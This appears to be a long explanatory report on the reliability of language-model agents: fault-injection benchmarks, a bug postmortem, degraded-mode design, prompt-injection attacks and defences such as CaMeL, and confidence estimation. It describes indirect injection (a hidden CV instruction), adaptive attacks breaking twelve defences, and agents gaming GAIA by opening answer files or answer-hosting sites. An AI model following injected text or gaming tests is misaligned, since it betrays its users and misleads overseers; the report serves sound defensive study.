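An operator can avoid giving agent A the two tasks it always fails, but can't protect against agent B's failures this way. With few runs, the measure gives scores that are too high, because runs sometimes agree by luck. A task that the agent has an even chance of completing should score 0, but its average score is 1/5 with five runs and 1/3 with three.

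Fault robustness is a ratio of accuracies:

*R* = min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, 1)

An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 with faults scores 72/80, or 0.90. An agent that completes 20 in both conditions scores 1, because the ratio measures only how much of its normal performance an agent keeps. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a score of 1.000 for both tool faults and reworded instructions, although the model completed only 20.5% of one benchmark's tasks.

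### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, calculating and reading files. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

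The agents attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team switched off random sampling, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. (The published τ-bench accuracies fit three runs better. The figures 79.5%, 60.3% and 20.5% are 62, 47 and 16 out of 78, which is 3 × 26, and none of them is possible with 130 runs.)

In further runs, the team changed the conditions in one of three ways:

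- **Tool faults.** A program selected each tool call with probability 0.2 and simulated a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a truncated reply.
- **Tool formats.** The team renamed fields and changed how tools presented data, so that a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".
- **Instructions.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations but the same meaning.

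### What the agents did well and badly

The scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), show the overall pattern. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages, and the GAIA figures come from its GAIA results page, *Benchmark*.

| | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
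| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to altered formats | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

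Accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency barely changed. GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60 means that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly four or more tasks in ten. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

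Across all 15 models, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports average accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that 24 months of new models brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The narrow range of the overall score is weak evidence for this, because even an inaccurate agent can score fairly high. The agent that scored 0.69 failed five tasks in six, but it earned credit for failing consistently and for having little accuracy to lose. The separate measures, such as the near-constant outcome consistency in the table, support the conclusion better.

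Most agents coped well with tool faults. Twelve of the 15 averaged at least 0.95 over the two benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 on GAIA was the clearest exception. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, with averages from 0.76 to 0.96. The losses were larger on GAIA, probably because a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and every later step builds on that mistake. An airline request leads to only a few sensible actions, however the customer words it.

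Newer models were mostly better calibrated, but many were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. The team asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, fell from 0.77 to 0.57 (0.5 is chance). The newer model's ratings therefore reflect its overall success rate more accurately but are less useful for choosing which answers a person should check. On τ-bench, most models would have gained nothing from handing over their least confident cases.

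Newer agents also broke fewer rules. GPT-4o judged the transcripts and flagged at least one violation in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's τ-bench runs and 6% of GPT-5.5's. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5's violations still averaged above medium severity, at 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

### What the fault scores leave out

The near-perfect scores for tool faults reflect a mild test. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the injector itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, so if the experiment followed this code, the share of calls with a visible fault was

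0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%.

An agent that makes ten calls would then encounter at least one fault in about 19% of tasks. If every injected fault had reached the agent, the figure would be 89%.

The faults were also easy to notice, since 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections. The other 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty replies. None was a complete, plausible reply with wrong data.

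Even the timeouts were simpler than real ones. In the pseudocode, a call that hits a fault never runs, so the agent can always repeat it safely. A real booking system may issue a refund and then lose the connection before confirming it, in which case an agent that tries again would refund the customer twice.

The most serious gap for safety is that the ratio does not distinguish safe failures from harmful ones. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 with faults. In the eight tasks lost to faults, the first agent stops and tells the customer that the booking system is unavailable. The second invents the missing details and books the wrong flights. Both score 0.90. If the penalty for a wrong action is 20 times that for a handover, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the faults add a penalty of 8 units for the first agent and 160 for the second.

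Rabanser and colleagues describe a robust agent as one that reports that a source is unavailable instead of making up its contents, but their formula doesn't distinguish between the two. A better test would count correct results, declared failures and undeclared wrong results separately. It would also have to include tasks the agent cannot finish, since stopping is the right response to those.

### Whether capability will bring reliability

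Rabanser and colleagues accept that better models would, in the limit, make a separate measure of reliability unnecessary, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But they argue that current agents are far from that point and that researchers keep moving them to harder tasks. Until then, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability as much as agents A and B above.

Their own results partly support the objection, since calibration, compliance and robustness to rewording generally improved in more capable models. Outcome consistency is the strongest evidence against it. Even high accuracy may not be enough for unattended work, because if an agent fails unpredictably on one task in a hundred, someone still has to check all hundred.

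A second objection is that consistency is not always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool. The researchers agree and suggest leaving out measures that don't suit the application.

They also list several limits. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each. A language model judged the safety violations, and the choice of measures is partly subjective. Turning off random sampling may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The study did not include deliberate attacks.

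The team found that agents on the GAIA benchmark could open a file containing the correct answer, and that many went straight to websites hosting copies of the answers. Agents that find answers this way appear more accurate, and probably more consistent, than they are. The team blocked both routes for the final results.

### Longer tasks

Many GAIA and τ-bench tasks are short. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. The average success rate was 76.3% for tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% for 5–30 minutes, 50.5% for 30–120 minutes and 52.1% for longer tasks.

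Results on short tasks were a poor guide to results on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, while DeepSeek V3 fell only from 92.9% to 79.8%. Between the shortest and longest tasks, scores halved for software engineering but barely changed for document processing. A document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a programming task of the same length needs 15–25.

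Khanal and colleagues found that some models' success rates fell faster with task length than they would if each step failed independently, and they attribute this to errors that persist from one step to the next. That explanation is incomplete, because persistence does harm only when the agent could otherwise have corrected its mistake. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of error, and any error fails the task. The agent would succeed 35% of the time if errors were independent and 90% of the time if they always occurred together. Success may also fall faster because longer tasks contain harder steps.

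The study's "Graceful Degradation Score" gives partial credit for finished subtasks and doesn't measure safe degradation. In one task, the agent must repair a program that queries a database too often. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but corrupts the data scores 0.60, while one that finds the cause, sees that it can't make the change safely and asks for help scores 0.25.

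The researchers also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector measures how varied the last few tool calls are, and it flagged the strongest models most often, including DeepSeek V3 in 19% of the longest tasks. They suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious plans. A simpler explanation is that the detector flags agents for using many different tools. Its threshold is 1.711 bits, and three tools can produce at most log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so an agent must use at least four in a short window to be flagged. The detector therefore misses an agent stuck repeating one call, but can flag one that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests.

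Some faults in this study were real rather than injected. In a trial run, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. Two others depended on a single hosting company and returned "no endpoints found" throughout the full run. Khanal and colleagues replaced all five for the main study, mostly with paid or more widely hosted models. They describe ReliabilityBench, another 2026 project, as the work closest to their own. It tests fault tolerance directly, but with only two models and short tasks.

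### Three bugs at Anthropic

A quota error is at least visible. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, although the service was returning answers as usual. The company explained the cause in September, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models had overlapped:

| Bug | What went wrong | Models affected |
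|---|---|---|
| Routing, from 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Output corruption, from 25 August | A misconfiguration made unsuitable tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Token selection, from 25 August | A code change exposed a compiler bug that sometimes gave wrong results when the software picked the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5, and possibly others |

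The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

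Anthropic gave several reasons for its slow response. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports looked like random, inconsistent decline. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred. The company's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A model's fault tolerance can therefore make faults harder for engineers to find and repair.

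Ordinary tests can miss such a bug because its effect can be smaller than the random variation in test results. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests and halves the accuracy on those. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.3 percentage points, but on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.3 points. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

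The explicit errors in the Princeton experiment do not resemble these bugs. An agent that retries after an error message gets no such message when the fault is in the model's own answers.

### What a degraded mode for an agent would contain

Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Khanal and colleagues tested a reduced mode that designers had specified in advance. For an airline agent like the one in τ-bench, such a design might look like this:

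| Mode | What the agent may do | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Look up and change bookings, and issue refunds up to a limit | All checks pass | Any check fails |
| Confirmation | Prepare changes, which an employee approves one by one | Tool errors pass a set rate, or test questions with known answers start to fail | Checks pass for a set period |
| Read-only | Look up bookings with a few essential tools | Replies from the database fail validation, or approvals take too long | Checks pass and an employee has reviewed unfinished changes |
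| Stopped | Nothing; staff receive the case and a log of every action | The agent repeats itself, or lookups are unreliable too | An employee restarts it |

Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits. If the instruction "do not change bookings" exists only in the prompt, the agent may ignore it, and a faulty model is the least likely to comply. Revoking the agent's write access to the database works whatever the model does. Removing tools the agent does not need also leaves it fewer ways to cause harm.

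Entry into a mode should depend mainly on simple external rules, which are more dependable than the agent's own confidence, given the discrimination scores above. For example, Khanal and colleagues' software stopped any run in which the agent made the same call with the same inputs three times within six steps. A second language model could watch for subtler problems, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that it would share the weaknesses of the agent it supervises. A server bug could also disable both models if they ran on the same servers.

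Human confirmation has the same weakness as Waymo's remote assistance in the San Francisco blackout, because a fault in a shared database would send every agent's changes to the same few employees at once. The design therefore moves agents to read-only mode when approvals take too long, rather than leaving customers in a growing queue.

Designers also need to plan how an agent stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, stopping a software agent can leave a customer without a flight if the agent has cancelled the old booking but not yet made the new one. Designers can avoid this by grouping the two steps so that the database carries out both or neither. Where that is impossible, the handover log should show which step the agent had reached.

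If the agent leaves a degraded mode after one successful call, an intermittent fault will switch it back and forth between modes, so the standard for leaving should be stricter than the one for entering. Before the agent resumes normal operation, the software should compare its record of attempted changes with the database, because some calls that appeared to fail may have succeeded.

Fault injection can test all of this if the faults include wrong but plausible data, lost confirmations and a quietly degraded model. For each kind of fault, testers would record how often the agent entered the right mode, how many harmful actions it took before doing so, and whether the bookings were correct after it returned to normal. They would also need long runs without faults to see how often the safeguards interrupt normal work, because staff may switch off a safeguard that keeps doing so.

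## Language-model agents that read hostile text

The Princeton researchers injected faults at random, but an attacker can choose the text that an agent reads, study how the agent reacts and try again. Agents are exposed to such attacks because much of their work is reading emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote.

### One channel for instructions and data

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a harmless case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's software instructs a language model to score whether each CV meets the requirements, then adds the CV's text. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model receives it with everything else and may follow it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate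 has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something the system will later read. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules.

The attack works because the software joins the recruiter's instruction and the CV into a single sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, and nothing in its design separates instructions from the text they apply to. Developers can put labels around the CV, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the labelled text as data.

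Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent boundary, and that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

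### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned a decade ago that a defence for an image classifier can easily look stronger than it is. Most attacks on these classifiers use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. Some defences hid or scrambled the gradient, so the standard attacks failed even though other changes to the image could still cause errors.

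*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its adaptive attacks, which take account of how a defence works, broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Adversarial training held up better. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the changed image with its correct label. The attacks therefore adapt to the classifier's weaknesses as it trains. RobustBench ranks such classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

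| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the leaderboard in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading classifier, from 2024, was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. It still mislabels more than a quarter of images under attack, and classifying images is far simpler than reading a document.

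These figures could still fall, because RobustBench ranks each classifier by its accuracy under the strongest known attack, whether standard or adaptive. One entry kept 71.28% accuracy under the standard attacks but 64.20% under a stronger one. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Unlike a certified radius, which is a mathematical guarantee, accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

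### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers had neglected this lesson when they turned to language models. Most had tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs with small computing budgets. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each.

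All the attacks worked as a loop in which the attacker proposed some texts, scored how close each came to the goal, kept the most promising and used the results to propose better ones. In some experiments another language model wrote the texts, and in one version that model was retrained on the scores. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

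The definition of success depended on the defence, because the team mostly followed the procedure in each original paper. Many of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as email and calendars. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, such as deleting a file. For a defence called StruQ, the attacker had to make the model produce a fixed phrase instead of the right answer. For jailbreaks, the model had to give a harmful answer. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that the scoring software had not counted them by mistake.

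| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats the trusted text, or adds a protective instruction | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96–98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
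| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method; Data Sentinel: every case tested |

The original papers on most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the rate was as low as 1% for the two prompting defences that the team tested there.

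The defences failed for different reasons. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. This does little against an injection worded as a necessary part of the user's task. The filters classified text without its context, and many successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions. A filter strict enough to block them would also block many genuine messages.

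Human competitors did better than the search program, collectively succeeding in 100% of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the program. The comparison favours the competitors, since only one of hundreds of people had to succeed in each scenario, but the maker of a widely used agent also faces many attackers.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that real attackers may lack, including ample computing power and, against the filters, access to the detector's confidence score. They defend this as standard practice in security, where a defence should not depend on a secret design or on attackers being unable to afford a day of computing. Their results show that the defences can be broken, but do not measure how much an attack costs or how often real attackers would succeed. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

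A low failure rate on a fixed test predicts the failure rate in use only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test, and an attacker can make sure they don't. An attacker who finds a single text that works can send it every time, as with the one dangerous load reading in 10,000. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can't prove a defence robust. At best, experiments can show that determined attackers tried to break it and failed.

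The length of a test also affects how secure a defence appears. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which attackers tried to make models reveal secrets. A sandwich defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds. The severity of the worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on the scale used in the experiment. A team that stopped after 25 rounds would have reported that leaks were rare and trivial.

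### From one attempt to a hundred

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To keep the attacker's chance below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

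Real attempts are not independent. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to attack, and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, an attack has succeeded on about 87% of the vulnerable tasks, or 43% of all tasks, compared with 63% if every task had the same 1% risk per attempt. Learning may raise the share, because an attacker who studies each failure may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

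The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate at the number of attempts they care about, because they can't calculate it reliably from the single-attempt rate.

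An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. If 100,000 agents each read the same web page once, and an injection on it works 0.1% of the time, it will hijack about 100 of them.

### Hardening the model

One defense against prompt injection is to train the model to resist it. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes the main methods. In an instruction hierarchy, the model learns to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything a tool returns. StruQ and SecAlign put reserved markers between instructions and data, and train the model to ignore any instructions in the data.

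Jatmo goes further by training a model for only one task, without first teaching it to follow instructions in general. The model is then unlikely to follow an injected command, but it can't do any other task. Only a model's developer can apply the other methods, so a grid operator that buys access to a model depends on the developer for them.

Developers also place classifiers around the model and publish the results of attack tests, often in "system cards" released with new models. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) summarized the June card for Claude Fable 5. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure from October, which implies that 2.87%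 of attacks succeeded.

| Model and test | Attack success | Attempts allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8%, rising to 78.6% | 1, rising to 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 57.1% | 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 19 scenarios | 0.1%, staying near zero | 1, rising to 100 | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
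| Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks on coding | 0.41% | 200 per scenario | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | 2.87% | Not stated | Cross |

The rows cannot be ranked because the tests differ too much. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but failed most of the time when it operated a screen. A buyer therefore needs results for an agent that uses similar tools and reads similar text to the one they plan to deploy.

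The meaning of a failure rate also depends on how many attempts it covers. If 2.87% is GPT-6 Sol's failure rate per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Fable 5's headline figure of 0.41% is similarly ambiguous. If it is a rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 56% over 200 independent attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the defence is much stronger.

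Comparisons within a single test do show progress. Fable 5's rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview's was 0.1%, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. Two later models continued the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes it as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, though Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

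A model that resists nearly all attacks in a small set of scenarios may still fail in others. Even if no attack had succeeded in any of the 19 scenarios for Mythos Preview, up to about 15% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable (at 95% confidence). PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, just as developers have an interest in reporting that their models are secure.

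Training on more injection attacks can make agents easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may contain thousands of versions of one idea, and a model trained on it could learn to recognize that idea but remain vulnerable to others.

### Whether hardening could be enough

David C expects the risk to remain. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its high privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that training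 and prompting improve a model's behaviour but "remain statistical".

The best case for relying on hardening is that a defence doesn't have to be perfect. People, like agents, receive instructions and information through the same channel, and fraudsters sometimes fool them, yet banks and hospitals function, partly because failed frauds can expose the fraudster. An attack on an agent may also leave traces, such as rejected tool calls. David C recommends monitoring for these because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack.

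A calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting staff, who then lock the attacker out for good. However long the attacker continues, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

*p* / (*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

For *p* = 1% this is about 17%, and for *p* = 0.1% it is about 2%. Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed in either case. By this argument, the fall in success rates since 2025 could make hardening sufficient for many uses, even if hardening never removes the flaw.

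The argument is reasonable for an agent that sorts CVs, but it is much weaker for one that can open breakers. An attacker may be able to buy access to the same model, practise on a private copy of the system, and send only the attack that works. The operator would then see no failed attempts. Nor does a developer's test limit how inventive future attackers can be, as the 12 broken defences show. A 2% chance of a successful attack may also be far too high where one success could cut power to a hospital. (Some systems have a legal duty to resist attacks as well, under the EU AI Act.)

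Detecting hostile text can create a new weakness. If suspicious text switches the grid adviser to a reduced mode, an attacker who can't hijack the adviser can still plant such text to keep it in that mode. Many suspicious notes at once could also overload the staff who review them, as confirmation requests did at Waymo during the blackout. The reduced mode therefore has to be usable for as long as an attack lasts.

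### CaMeL and other limits on what a fooled model can do

Another response is to assume that some text will fool the model, and to restrict what the model can do after reading it. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, after reading a contractor's note, the grid adviser could do only what the contractor may do, which does not include opening breakers.

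The rule can leave an agent able to do little. An agent that reads notes from ten contractors would keep only the privileges that all ten share. It would lose the others for the whole task, even if the notes affect only one step.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, applies restrictions to individual pieces of data instead. Suppose the operator asks the grid adviser to send the list of lines mentioned in today's maintenance notes to the shift supervisor. In a CaMeL design, this would happen as follows:

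1. **Planning.** A planning model sees the operator's request but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, extracts the line numbers, looks up the supervisor's address and sends the message.
2. **Running the plan.** An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, carries out the program. Nothing in the notes can add a step to it.
3. **Reading.** When the program needs information from the notes, the interpreter passes them to a separate reading model. This model returns the line numbers in a fixed format and has no access to any tools.
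4. **Labelling.** The interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. Anything calculated from the value inherits the label.
5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with written policies. For example, a policy could allow line numbers from the notes to go to control-room staff but never into a breaker command.

Suppose a contractor's note contains an instruction to open a breaker. The model that reads the note may be completely fooled, but it has no tool for opening breakers, and the program has no step that opens one. The interpreter and the policies provide the protection, so it does not depend on how well either model resists attack. The runtime monitors used with aircraft networks are similar in this respect. Engineers could also verify the interpreter with the methods described earlier for ordinary software.

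This defence makes an agent somewhat less useful. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Some tasks are hard to plan before reading anything. If the operator asks the agent to "do whatever today's notes require", the right steps depend on the notes, so they can't be planned in advance. Someone also has to write the policies for every tool and update them when the tools change.

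CaMeL also doesn't stop a note from making the reading model return false information. In the example, the supervisor might receive a list with a dangerous line missing, even though every step and permission was correct. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude such attacks, which change only the text a user reads. This is a large gap for an adviser whose main product is text, so the operator needs independent readings to check the advice against.

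Information can also leak through side channels, where an outsider infers a secret from the agent's visible behaviour, such as how many times it contacts a website. Policies may require the user to approve a doubtful action, but people who see many approval requests tend to accept them without much thought. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes an attacker's text into it, the planning model will read that text as an instruction.

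*CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, lists several other designs that restrict different parts of the agent. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity also attach security labels to data, Progent lets developers program limits on the use of each tool, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions separately from one another.

### Tests that compare the two approaches

Restricting the system did not clearly help in one of the few direct comparisons. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, tested two forms of privilege control, one modelled on CaMeL and the other on Progent. It ran five models on the same 200 combinations of attack and task, with each control and without it. In nine of the ten comparisons, the margins of error for the defended and undefended agents overlapped. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections, produced a measurable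 improvement.

The researchers limit their conclusion about privilege controls to their own adaptations, which worked at the level of the shell, the command line through which an agent can run almost any program. That may explain the poor result, because a rule that allows or forbids the whole shell can't separate harmless commands from harmful ones. The policy has to examine what each command does. CaMeL's guarantee applies only when the plan is fixed and the policies cover the dangerous actions, so an adaptation that doesn't meet both conditions can still be called CaMeL but lacks the guarantee.

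The good result for Meta-SecAlign should also be read with caution. Nasr and colleagues, who spell the name slightly differently, broke the same defence in 96% of cases with an adaptive search. The two findings are compatible, because training can block many existing attacks and still fail against one designed to defeat it. The benchmark shows how well the defence resists existing attacks, but a critical system must also withstand attacks tailored to its defences.

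A simple output filter performed much better in the experiment with secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter followed fixed rules, unlike the learned detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated. Combining several defences that relied on the model did not prevent every leak, but it limited the worst severity to 0.10 over 5,000 attacks. Each of those defences alone allowed leaks with a severity of 0.9 or more.

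The filter's task was unusually well defined because its designers knew in advance which secrets it had to keep from leaking. The overload check described earlier for the grid adviser's commands has a similarly well-defined task. There is no comparable check for the adviser's written advice, so that advice still depends on a model that is hard to fool and an operator who can check what it writes.

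## Language models asked how sure they are

An operator who can't check all of a language model's advice about the grid needs to know which parts to check. A breast-screening network produces a score for every scan, but a language model produces text, so engineers need another way to get a confidence figure. They can use the probabilities of its tokens, ask it for a figure, compare several of its answers to the same question, or read its internal activity.

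### Token probabilities, stated confidence and probes

One method needs no extra computing from the model. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This works only if the developer makes the probabilities available.

Token probabilities work best when there are few possible answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chart of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a reward.

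In free text, the probabilities also reflect the choice of words. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" and so look unsure of a fact it always gets right. Models that reason in writing before they answer look too sure, because the reasoning usually settles on an answer and the model repeats it with near certainty, even if it is wrong.

Asking the model for its confidence as a percentage works in any chat window and uses a few extra tokens. But the percentage is generated text, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often the answers are right. The typical failure is overconfidence, with nearly every answer rated above 90%. In a variant called P(True), the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token for "true".

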